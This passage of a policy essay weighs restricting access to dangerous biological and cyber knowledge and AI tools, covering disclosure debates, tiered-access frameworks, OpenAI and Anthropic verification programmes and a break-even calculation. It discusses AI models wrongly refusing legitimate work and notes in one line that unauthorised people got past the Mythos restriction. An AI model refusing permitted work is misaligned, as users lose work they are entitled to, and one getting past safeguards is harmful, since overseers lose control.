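An access restriction that will eventually fail can still be useful if defenders prepare in the meantime. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, though she opposes trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities scarce forever. The first model with a given ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls fast, so governments enforcing a permanent ban would have to monitor more and more people with less and less success. Toner calls the interval before a capability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. During it, governments could help hospitals and power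 companies secure their networks, stockpile protective equipment or improve disease monitoring. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this buffer.

In biology the interval can be several years. Esvelt reports that other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance within a year, undergraduates can do so after about five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13. Computer security now moves faster. Anthropic told the US government and industry partners about weaknesses its Mythos model had found in cryptographic algorithms before publishing them in July 2026 (The Decoder, *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*). The following month, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat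 warning*, 2026), a period their letter called the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A few months may be enough to repair a lot of software, but they help little if work on a vaccine has not yet begun.

How long a discoverer waits before disclosing a threat should therefore depend on whether a defence exists or can be developed. Esvelt invented a form of *gene drive*, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild species, and told nobody until he was confident that others could detect such a change and reverse it. If a countermeasure looks feasible but does not exist yet, he recommends developing it privately before disclosing the threat. If no countermeasure looks feasible, he recommends staying silent. This is a permanent restriction rather than a delay, so Toner's objections to permanent restriction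 apply, at least where other people are likely to make the same discovery.

Another argument is that publication is permanent. A journal that withholds a method this year can print it next year, but it cannot retrieve a method that readers have copied. Waiting therefore keeps both options available while the danger is uncertain. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a serious hazard does more harm than overestimating it. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, cites horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists assembled from synthetic DNA. After they published their methods, news coverage brought the implications to a much larger audience.

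Restrictions are easier to reverse. After complaints that its models refused too many legitimate requests, Anthropic updated them in September 2026 and said that safeguards would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Lifting a restriction does not recover the lost time, though. If secrecy delays a treatment by two years, ending the secrecy cannot help the patients who died waiting. A weakness in a computer system can also become harder to remove as more products depend on the system. And a restriction can be reversed in practice only if somebody has a reason to review it, which is a good argument for giving each one an expiry date.

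### Applicants leave a record

People who ask for access usually have to say who they are and what they want. The man who ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995 aroused suspicion because he was dealing with a supplier. Moulange says that companies that make DNA to order are supposed to refuse and flag orders for dangerous sequences, and may report them to the authorities. A refusal can start an investigation, even if the applicant could have succeeded elsewhere.

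*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents in sensitive research. Trusted institutions would use the agents through a monitored online service, with identity checks and detailed audits. If the operator saw signs of dangerous intent, it would cut off access at once and trace the request to a person and an institution. The developer of an open-weight model has no such record of requests, because people can run the model on their own computers.

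Records deter people who mind getting caught. Esvelt thinks zealots cannot be deterred, so for them a record helps only if someone notices it in time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends logging and auditing but warns that human review may become perfunctory and that no single safeguard is enough. Records also don't help against people who never apply for access.

### The pandemic recipe and the 90-day rule

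All these arguments assume that some knowledge becomes more dangerous as more people acquire it. MadHatter, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, denied this in *My Mental Model of Infohazards* (2023), arguing that nothing can be very dangerous if everyone knows how it works. In MadHatter's view, secrets shared by several people eventually come out, so keeping one within a small group is mostly a way for its members to gain an advantage. MadHatter concluded that anyone who knows of an information hazard and thinks somebody else knows it too has a duty to broadcast it.

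Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the first claim was the crux and that the post gave no argument for it. MadHatter then defended it by arguing that every dangerous process has a step that limits how fast or how often people can carry it out, and that governments can regulate that step. Everyone knows how a country might get a nuclear weapon, for example, but other countries watch for purchases of the specialised equipment.

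Byrnes asked about a case with no such step, in which an expert finds an easy way to make deadly new pandemics with widely available equipment. Should the expert publish the instructions on a blog and advertise them on a billboard in Times Square?

MadHatter answered by borrowing the rules of computer security. The expert should tell the relevant authority, presumably the CDC, and wait for permission. If the CDC refused to discuss it seriously, the expert could use the industry's usual 90-day deadline. If the CDC engaged in good faith, the expert should wait as long as it asked, even if that took decades, unless it seemed to be stalling for its own advantage.

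The 90-day deadline exists to make a software company write a patch, but publishing pandemic information after 90 days would put no useful pressure on anyone. Byrnes imagined the CDC replying that it had been working on pandemic defence for decades, would not finish soon, and could not regulate equipment that was already everywhere. His own time limit was infinite, and he saw no reason to fear that the CDC would release a pandemic itself.

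MadHatter objected that the details of how to make viruses more dangerous had been fairly public for decades. Byrnes responded by asking how likely it was that an intelligent person with a high-school biology education, $10,000, six months and an ordinary college laboratory could make a vaccine-resistant measles virus. He thought the chance was about zero. He also asked whether MadHatter would wave a magic wand that could raise it to 90%.

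MadHatter preferred a different wand, one that would give the knowledge to every government on Earth, starting with MadHatter's own, which is far from telling everyone. MadHatter conceded that the original account had probably left out something important, agreed to add responsible disclosure to the post, and told another commenter that a simple recipe for a huge explosive would be a counterexample if one were possible. But MadHatter stood by the clarified post and attributed much of the disagreement to unusual political beliefs.

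Byrnes's example refutes the universal claim, but it doesn't show that such a recipe exists, because he stipulated that the method was easy, the equipment was common and no defence existed. Martin Randall, who reviewed the post later, defended a more modest version of MadHatter's position. He argued that a person who discovers a hazard is not clever enough to judge alone whether anyone can mitigate it, and that the authorities who could mitigate it may not share that person's values. Randall thought this favoured responsible disclosure over telling nobody or telling everybody.

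### Where biosecurity specialists disagree

The people who handle such information professionally do not agree either. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 experienced specialists, including government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers. The most cautious worries that even acknowledging a possible harm could inspire someone to attempt it. This specialist would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need it. Another would stop publicising the genetic sequences of newly found pathogens with pandemic potential, although an influential American report recommended in 2004 that such data be public.

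Several others think there is already too much secrecy. One struggled to define the problem when they entered the field because colleagues would not describe it. Another thinks exciting stories about plagues built in garages inspire attackers more than an honest account of the expense, the obstacles and the likelihood of arrest would. The same person complains that governments withhold some dangerous sequences from the people who screen DNA orders.

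One specialist rejects the argument about hurdles outright, arguing that a capable adversary can read the scientific literature anyway and an incapable one could not do much with a new idea. Lewis and colleagues worry about people in between, who could carry out a plan they would not have thought of. The number of such people is an empirical question, and another specialist admits to having no good figures on how likely malicious people are to try.

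The 11 are not a representative sample, so counting how many take each side would mean little. They disagree mostly about how freely to discuss threats and weaknesses, and none argues for publishing step-by-step instructions, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

### How far the gatekeeper has to be trusted

One of these specialists complains more personally that a few people in biosecurity have used worries about information hazards to gain a great deal of power. In this specialist's view, the group's error rate, where the specialist can check it, is too high to justify such trust, and secrecy makes the group's other mistakes impossible to find. The specialist still keeps the group's secrets to be cooperative. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* likewise accepts that restricting access concentrates power.

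Supporters of restriction answer that the gatekeeper only has to be less likely to cause a disaster than the most dangerous person who would otherwise get the information. This is why Byrnes could trust the CDC with a pandemic recipe without admiring how it is run.

They also want checks on gatekeepers. Esvelt says that health agencies should never review the security risks of their own proposals or appoint and dismiss their own overseers, and he criticises the US National Institutes of Health for doing so. For DNA orders, he has proposed a network of screening servers that would use encryption to keep the orders and the list of hazards confidential, while third parties verified that the servers were working as claimed. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* calls for stronger oversight of experiments that could increase pandemic risks, and for more transparency in how reviewers assess them.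 The rules, the reviewers' identities and the reasons for their decisions can be made public without revealing the dangerous details.

This reply is strongest when the gatekeeper has no use for what it is guarding. Esvelt argues that pandemic viruses have negligible tactical value for powerful states because nobody can aim them, although the Soviet Union developed biological weapons anyway. A capable AI model, by contrast, is useful for almost everything, including surveillance and propaganda. MadHatter's worry about governments and large companies controlling the best language models is therefore more plausible than the same worry about the CDC and a virus. A gatekeeper who can benefit from exclusive access needs much closer supervision.

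## The case for graded access by verified people

Publishing a finding and suppressing it both treat every reader alike. In their 2018 paper on information hazards in biotechnology, Gregory Lewis and his co-authors suggested aiming instead for *differential disclosure*, which means disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. For example, a researcher who finds a software flaw can report it to the manufacturer before telling the public, which gives the manufacturer time to write a patch without alerting attackers.

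Supporters of this principle want to restrict a narrow band of material, share it with people who can use it well, and leave the rest open. The principle counts against the 2013 decision to withhold the botulinum toxin sequence, for example, because that decision kept defenders out along with everyone else. A system of graded access needs somebody to identify suitable people, give them the material and notice if they misuse it. No such system existed in 2012, when flu researchers needed one in a hurry.

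### The bird flu papers and the IBBIS files

In 2011, the US biosecurity advisory board reviewed two bird flu papers, one from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both groups had altered H5N1 viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The board wanted the methods removed from the published papers but shared with researchers who needed them, such as those watching for worrying changes in natural viruses.

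Nobody could say who would decide which scientists qualified, which country's law applied, and what to do about a reader who passed the methods on. A list of trusted Americans would have left out many of the people who monitor the virus where it circulates. Flu specialists who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be ready in time for these papers, and they favoured eventual publication in full. The board changed its mind in March, and by the end of June *Nature* and *Science* had printed the revised papers, methods included.

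This is weak evidence against managed access, because nobody got as far as trying it. It is better evidence that a channel for managed access has to be in place before someone writes a dangerous paper.

In 2025 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* about the screening of DNA orders. Some of the data and tools behind it were too sensitive to post online. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, report that Microsoft had arranged tiered access to them through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which holds the files. Anyone can read the study, so people whom IBBIS refuses can still learn its findings.

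Carter and Butchello also describe an unnamed small international organisation in much the same position. It planned to check an applicant's identity, then their connection with the life sciences, then whether they had a reasonable explanation for wanting the material. More sensitive files would require more of these checks. Each user would sign an agreement whose terms depended on the files. The organisation had fairly mundane worries about staff time for every applicant, legal fees and export controls.

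### Four risk levels for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity specialists. It covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as those that predict a protein's shape or help design a vaccine. The developer first rates how much the tool could help someone cause harm. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is at level 1, while one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on their variants is at level 4. Who may use the tool then depends on its level and how much of the tool they will be given.

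| Risk level | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the host's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

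The checks accumulate from one row to the next. To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, an applicant needs a working email address or phone number and a plausible connection with a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, they also prove their identity more firmly, with a government document or a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for instance through publications or their employer's work. An applicant with a specific project supplies evidence such as grant papers, or the name of a colleague who can confirm the plans. The developer or a hosting platform does the checking. (DNA companies often demand more than this for risky orders, including a biosafety officer's signature, but they are shipping physical material.)

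People who use the hosted version face lighter checks because the host can log queries, notice odd patterns, ask the user about them and refuse further answers. None of this works once somebody has downloaded the model. A licence can forbid them to share it, as the framework recommends at levels 3 and 4, but the developer cannot retrieve the copy and can only enforce the licence by taking action against the person who broke it.

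Hosting can also widen access. A scientist with little computing power or programming experience may find a free download useless but benefit from a website that runs the model for them. This fairly answers critics who equate restriction with exclusion, at least where somebody pays for the website. Small academic groups often can't afford to, and staff turnover makes it hard for them to maintain even simple checks. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms. Their interviewees warned that foreign scientists might distrust a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers may not want to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

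### Five levels for data

Restricting a finished model achieves less if other people can train a similar one on the same data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for controlling the data. It points out that ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data.

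Their five *Biosecurity Data Levels* run from BDL-0 to BDL-4:

- BDL-0 is the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 is data from which a model could learn what viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms generally look like. Users need managed access, and the holder logs what they do and limits how much they can take.
- BDL-2 concerns traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals. Users need an accredited identity and a hardware key, and hidden marks in the data help officials trace a leak.
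- BDL-3 concerns traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people. Somebody must approve each use.
- BDL-4 concerns changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms. Applicants undergo screening in advance.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, where they run their code on isolated computers that hold the data instead of taking the data away. The researcher and their institution would first sign an agreement that limits the work to approved purposes. Before any result leaves, a reviewer would check whether it reveals something dangerous, and a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. If the operator later withdrew permission, the user would have no copy of the data to give back.

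Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model is a much bigger job, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments haven't been shown to work at that scale. They want Congress to pay for a platform so that small laboratories can comply.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to government grantees. Restrictions would end for data on any pathogen while it is causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing matters most then.

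The plan covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. Its levels also rest on the hypothesis that measurements of what a virus does are far more useful to a model than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If such models keep improving, the plan would be placing its strictest controls on the wrong data.

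### Asking the employer to vouch

A host that has never met an applicant is badly placed to judge them. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) would instead have applicants vetted by universities, hospitals, companies and other institutions that already supervise biologists. They borrow the idea from banks, which must verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. They argue that screening a protein-design tool's output can't be enough by itself, because software can't reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous.

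In the first of their scheme's three tiers, a researcher applies through their institution, which confirms who they are and vouches for the proposed use. The host decides which institutions it trusts and asks more of them when the tool is riskier. It also refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions or terrorism list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher can find an institution to sponsor them, which then answers for their conduct.

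The second tier screens the tool's output for resemblance to known pathogens and hazardous functions, and the third checks for suspicious patterns over time. Both compare the work with its stated purpose. A scientist developing a flu vaccine will produce sequences that resemble flu proteins, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The same output from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would prompt a closer look. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

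A user who breaks the rules would lose access, and so might an institution that keeps vouching for such people, which gives employers a strong reason to vet carefully. Hosts would share lists of excluded users to stop them from moving to another host, but one host's mistake could then bar a scientist from all of them. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals procedures to each host, which seems a serious gap in a scheme with shared blacklists.

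### Credentials for sensitive questions

General-purpose chatbots have users who aren't scientists and have no institution to vouch for them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes asking for credentials only when an answer falls into a sensitive category. The developer and outside experts would sort topics by risk and decide what check each requires. Basic biology might need none, some laboratory techniques an identity document, and a few specialised subjects a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system would identify its category and look up the user's verified credentials. It could then answer, refuse while naming the missing credential, or, in doubtful cases, answer with extra logging and review.

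In the mildest form of graded access, the developer would offer verification only for requests that it would otherwise refuse. This could reduce wrongful refusals but not add to them, because nobody who gets an answer today would lose it. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. That is probably right, but an attacker with genuine credentials would get answers that were previously refused to everyone.

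Wybitul also considers requiring credentials for some questions that chatbots currently answer, because an attacker can sometimes learn something harmful from a series of innocent-looking questions. This would inconvenience legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and compares this with an existing safety filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But the burden would be uneven, because a virologist would run into the rule on the first day and most people would never notice it. How much it burdens the virologist depends on the check. Commercial identity verification costs less than $2 per person, but a biosafety certificate may be unobtainable in some countries.

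The proposal needs software that can sort answers into the right categories, and Wybitul says nobody has validated any of the three suggested methods for this.

### OpenAI's programmes for biology

OpenAI relies more on approving the user than these designs do. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers free use of the model for defensive projects. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, qualified developers anywhere in the world may apply, and the company opened a separate route for US and allied government bodies. Early partners included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines.

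Applicants describe their team, their project and how they will share the results, and they answer questions about biosecurity and access controls. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company then checks whether the organisation has a legitimate mission and a credible use for the model, governs its research properly and can control who uses the account. For applicants outside government, it also verifies the business. Customers must limit access to staff who need it and have controls against insider threats. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) specifies that the model's approved uses exclude the "dangerous gain-of-function" research that the US government has stopped funding.

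Approved users face few barriers. OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats the approval process as the primary safeguard. The model should still refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, but no automated system blocks dangerous answers as the model produces them. OpenAI looks for misuse using automated classifiers, account signals and, where available, specialist reviewers. It can ask a customer for information, or narrow or end their access.

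The gain in ability is modest. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on OpenAI's test of applied life-science research, against 58.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a virology troubleshooting test. Much of the benefit of approval may therefore come from getting answers to questions the ordinary model would refuse.

Organisations that want the ordinary models for biology can apply to a different programme. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require them to name someone responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The company can suspend access at its sole discretion. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the company receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback to the applicants it rejects from that programme. They may revise and resubmit, but an honest applicant may never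 learn which doubt to address.

### Anthropic's programmes for computer security

Anthropic began with a short list of organisations and later opened applications more widely. Its publicly available models block most computer-security work. From about April 2026, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) recounts, Project Glasswing gave its more capable Mythos model to organisations that secure the most critical software, while a separate verification programme served other security professionals. In October the company replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the conditions:

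| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they show | Identity, a description of their work and, for organisations, basic account security | Also a record of professional testing, background checks on staff and stricter security | Also authority to test such systems, and why the tier below is not enough |
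| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic decides who gets access, and the US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier. Anthropic generally keeps users' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It bans certain activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

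OpenAI approves an organisation and then removes most refusals, so admitting the wrong customer could cause serious harm. Anthropic ties each tier to particular kinds of work and keeps some filters running. This limits the damage from a bad decision, but approved users still sometimes meet refusals for permitted work. Anthropic also admits individuals to its lowest tier, which is sensible because independent researchers find many security flaws. Smaller testing firms have their own route to the middle tier, using evidence such as certified staff and a recent client reference.

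Anthropic (2026) reported in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, but that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The journalist Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes repair as the real bottleneck. In August, Anthropic had announced a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers make repairs, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

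### Choosing defenders instead of waiting for them

Application programmes favour organisations that know about them and have staff to fill in the forms. Advocates of *differential access* in computer security want AI developers to seek out the defenders who matter most. The developer would first rate a model's skills in several areas of security, on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state, and use the highest score. It would then set a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and pick defenders according to how securely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them.

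For a weak model, the developer would promote access as widely as possible, perhaps by releasing it openly or paying for its adoption. For a stronger model, the developer would manage access. The most dangerous models would be closed by default, except to a few carefully chosen defenders. Without that exception, a state that stole such a model or built its own would face defenders who had no experience with anything like it.

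Makers of operating systems and security products get access first in this scheme, because one repair by them protects millions of customers. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are harder cases because they are attractive targets with few security staff. They badly need help but are among the least able to keep a dangerous tool secure. Advocates of differential access accept that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

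One way round this is for the operator of a very capable model to keep the model to itself, but carry out simulated attacks for other organisations and give them the results. Anthropic has begun something similar, offering free security scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to organisations that run power, water and transport systems. A small utility could then benefit without passing the checks for the higher tiers. But outsiders can help only as many organisations as they have time for.

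### What an employer's name shows about intent

Most of these designs treat a job at a recognised institution as evidence of good faith, but it is rather poor evidence. An employer can tell whether a scientist is competent, but may have little idea what they would do with a dangerous method. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, where all the staff had respectable affiliations. The 30,000 people who Esvelt thinks could follow the simplest methods for making a pandemic virus all have doctorates, so many of them could presumably find an employer to vouch for them, and the test may be weakest for the people most able to do harm.

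It also excludes people who pose no threat. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone without an affiliation to use a tool that could design a pandemic pathogen. That is plausible for the most dangerous tools, but much less so for the milder ones their scheme could also cover.

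The designers largely concede that affiliation can't reveal intent, but they value it because it makes a user traceable and gives the employer something to lose. Feldman and colleagues expect their scheme to deter lone actors, but admit that a state could set up a front institution and that a patient insider would be hard to detect. They propose sponsorship for people without the usual credentials. For the same group, Carter and Butchello's interviewees want flexible criteria and human reviewers, and Wybitul suggests manual approval where the right certificate doesn't exist. Anthropic already accepts an individual's passport for its lowest tier.

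This answer is much weaker against the zealots whom Esvelt thinks nobody can deter. Access can also be stolen, and people without permission have already got past the restriction on Mythos. Flexible criteria add another risk, because a front organisation can use any alternative route meant for honest outsiders.

Checking people's logged work against their stated purpose looks more promising than relying on their employer's name. An impostor has to show a convincing affiliation only once, but would have to keep up a false research purpose through months of logged work. Even so, a malicious scientist on a real vaccine project could have a legitimate reason for almost everything in the log.

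## When a restriction does more harm than good: a worked calculation

Any check on applicants will admit some attackers and turn away some honest people. Whether the check is still worth having depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. Opponents of restriction, supporters and advocates of managed access can all make their case using the same few quantities, which makes it easier to see what they disagree about.

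### The break-even condition

Suppose people apply to a gatekeeper for a dangerous method or tool. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Honest applicants | 99,990 |
| *M* | Malicious applicants | 10 |
| *a* | Share of honest applicants whom the gatekeeper refuses | 5% |
| *r* | Share of malicious applicants whom the gatekeeper refuses | 60% |
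| *b* | Share of refused attackers who find a bypass | 0%, then 80% |
| *D* | Expected harm from one attacker who gets access | Left open |
| *V* | Value lost per wrongful refusal | Left open |

The wrongful refusals cost *HaV*. The gatekeeper also refuses *Mr* attackers, but a share *b* of them get the same thing elsewhere, so the harm prevented is *Mr*(1 − *b*)*D*. The restriction does more good than harm if the second amount is larger, which is the same as saying

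D/V > (H/M) × (a/r) × 1/(1 − b)

The left side is the number of wrongful refusals worth accepting to stop one attacker. The right side is the number the gatekeeper makes for each attacker it stops. This second number grows when attackers are rarer, when the gatekeeper is worse at telling them from honest people, and when the restriction is easier to bypass.

In the example, there are 9,999 honest applicants for every attacker, and the gatekeeper is 12 times as likely to refuse an attacker as an honest person. If no refused attacker finds a bypass, the restriction does more good than harm when stopping one attacker prevents more harm than about 830 wrongful refusals cause. If 80% of refused attackers find a bypass, only 1.2 of the example's ten attackers are stopped, and the threshold rises to about 4,200 wrongful refusals.

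If a wrongful refusal wastes $2,000 of somebody's time, stopping an attacker has to prevent about $1.7 million of expected harm to justify the restriction, or $8.3 million with the bypass. *D* is an average over attackers, most of whom would fail or give up. If one in 1,000 would succeed, a success would have to cause $1.7 billion of harm, or $8.3 billion with the bypass. Few burglaries or data thefts do nearly that much harm, but a pandemic easily could. If each wrongful refusal instead ends a $200,000 project, these thresholds rise a hundredfold, and it is much less clear whether the restriction is justified, even for a pandemic.

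### Why almost everyone refused is honest

The gatekeeper in the example refuses about 5,000 honest people and six attackers, so about 99.9% of those refused are honest. Better screening would hardly change this. For attackers to make up even half of the refusals, the gatekeeper would have to refuse no more than one in about 16,700 honest applicants while still refusing six attackers out of ten.

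The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) makes the same point about laboratory staff. When fewer than about one person in 1,000 is a threat, screening requires extremely accurate tests, and there are none for this purpose. The report borrows an example in which an agency gives lie detector tests to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the test is set to catch eight of the spies, it also flags 1,598 loyal employees, and reducing that number to about 40 means missing eight of the ten spies.

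So the complaint that a restriction mainly keeps out good actors is nearly always true by headcount, because attackers are rare. It would be true whether the restriction prevented a catastrophe or nothing at all. To settle whether the restriction is worthwhile, a critic also has to estimate *D*, *V* and *b*.

The lie-detector example also shows why a gate can be worth having and still be too strict. The lenient setting flags about 20 loyal employees for each spy it catches, and the sensitive one about 200. Switching from the lenient setting to the sensitive one catches six more spies but flags 1,558 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. An agency willing to flag up to 220 loyal employees to catch one more spy should therefore not go as far as the sensitive setting, even though that setting's average of 200 is within its limit. The same test applies to every check a gatekeeper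 considers adding.

*V* is also an average, and it can hide large differences between people. The National Research Council points out that an employer with plenty of candidates loses little by rejecting a good one, but that senior posts in this research have few qualified candidates. Losing one of them may do far more harm than turning away a hundred people with a passing interest.

### Honest people can use a bypass too

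The jump from 830 to 4,200 assumes that only attackers find substitutes, but honest people often do too. If an open-weight model gives the same answer as a restricted one, a refused chemist can download it as easily as a terrorist can. If honest people recover 80% of their loss this way, *V* falls to a fifth of its former size. This cancels the effect of the attackers' substitution, so the restriction does little harm or good, much as the two effects cancel in Anderson's result about open and closed systems.

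The objection that attackers can bypass a restriction is strong when the way around it suits them better than it suits honest users, for instance because it is illegal or because an honest user's employer forbids it, as when a hospital cannot use a stolen copy. Critics who assume that every attacker will get around the restriction, while every honest user loses all the benefit of access, need to explain why the two groups would differ.

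### What paperwork does

The calculation so far leaves out people who want access but give up when they see the form. Paperwork deters casual applicants more than determined ones, and an attacker who has been planning for months is presumably determined.

Suppose 20% of the honest people and one of the ten attackers give up at this stage. The gate now keeps out about 24,000 honest people and, on average, 6.4 attackers, which raises the break-even figure from 830 to about 3,750. This is probably too harsh on the gate, since people who abandon a form often didn't want access much. If they lose a tenth as much as a refused applicant, the figure falls to about 940.

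Supporters of restriction point out that some attackers are casual too. If five of the ten gave up at the form, the figure would be about 750, which is better than with no form. But an attacker who is put off by a form would probably have done less damage than one who fills it in, so counting them equally overstates the form's benefit.

Restrictions also burden the honest people who are approved. In the original example, if each of these 95,000 people loses a tenth of *V* through time spent applying and delay, their total loss is nearly twice the loss from all the wrongful refusals. The speed of decisions can therefore matter as much as their accuracy.

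### One leaker among many insiders

People who already have access can defeat a restriction by passing on what they know. If each of *N* insiders has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a secret document went to 13,171 people, the number that Morse gives for the select agent programme at the end of 2012, and that *p* was one in 100,000. The chance of a leak would be about 12% a year and 73% over ten years. With the 8,902 people whom the Federal Select Agent Program counted in 2024, it would be about 8.5% a year. (These people have approval to work with pathogens and do not share one secret document. The numbers only give a realistic size for a large vetted group.)

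The weakest part of this calculation is the value of *p*, the chance that any one person leaks in a given year. Grimes (2016) used the same expression in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay hidden, and estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The estimates ranged from about four in a million, for the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, to about 245 in a million, for bad forensic science at the FBI. With 13,171 people, the chance of a leak each year is 5% at the lowest estimate and 96% at the highest.

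Grimes deliberately kept the estimates low by counting whole workforces, although most employees did not know the secret. But all three secrets came out because insiders thought their employer was doing wrong and exposed it. A scientist who agrees that a method should stay secret has no such motive. The 12% figure is best read as a warning about large *N*, since the risk of a leak can be considerable in a large enough group even when each person is very trustworthy.

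Reducing the number of insiders later slows the growth of the cumulative risk of exposure but cannot reverse it. Grimes's original curves showed this risk eventually falling as conspirators died, an error that *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed.

A single leak permanently ends a document's secrecy because the copies can't be recalled. After that, *b* is close to 100%. If the gatekeeper in the example kept refusing people for ten years, even after a leak, and the annual risk of a leak was 12%, the document would stay secret for about five and a half of those years on average. The break-even figure would rise from 830 to about 1,500, assuming every attacker could find the leaked copy.

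Somebody who leaks a password to a hosted AI model gives away much less, because the operator can close the account and leave the recipient with only the answers already obtained. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, explains that cryptographers would rather depend on secret keys than on secret designs. They can use different keys at different times and places, so a lost key does limited damage, and a design is much harder to replace. The exception for AI is theft of the model's parameters, which can be copied like any other file. For that risk, *N* is the number of people who can copy the file, not the number of customers.

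With managed access to documents, each newly approved reader means one less person shut out, but also one more who might leak. If each reader has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking per year, going from 1,000 readers to 10,000 raises the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to about 9.5%. A hosted service can admit many more people before leaks become as serious.

### Swire's four cases

The break-even condition counts refusals, but it does not explain why secrecy protects a troopship and fails to protect a web browser. The legal scholar Peter Swire took up that puzzle in 2004. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the article, Swire asks how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases:

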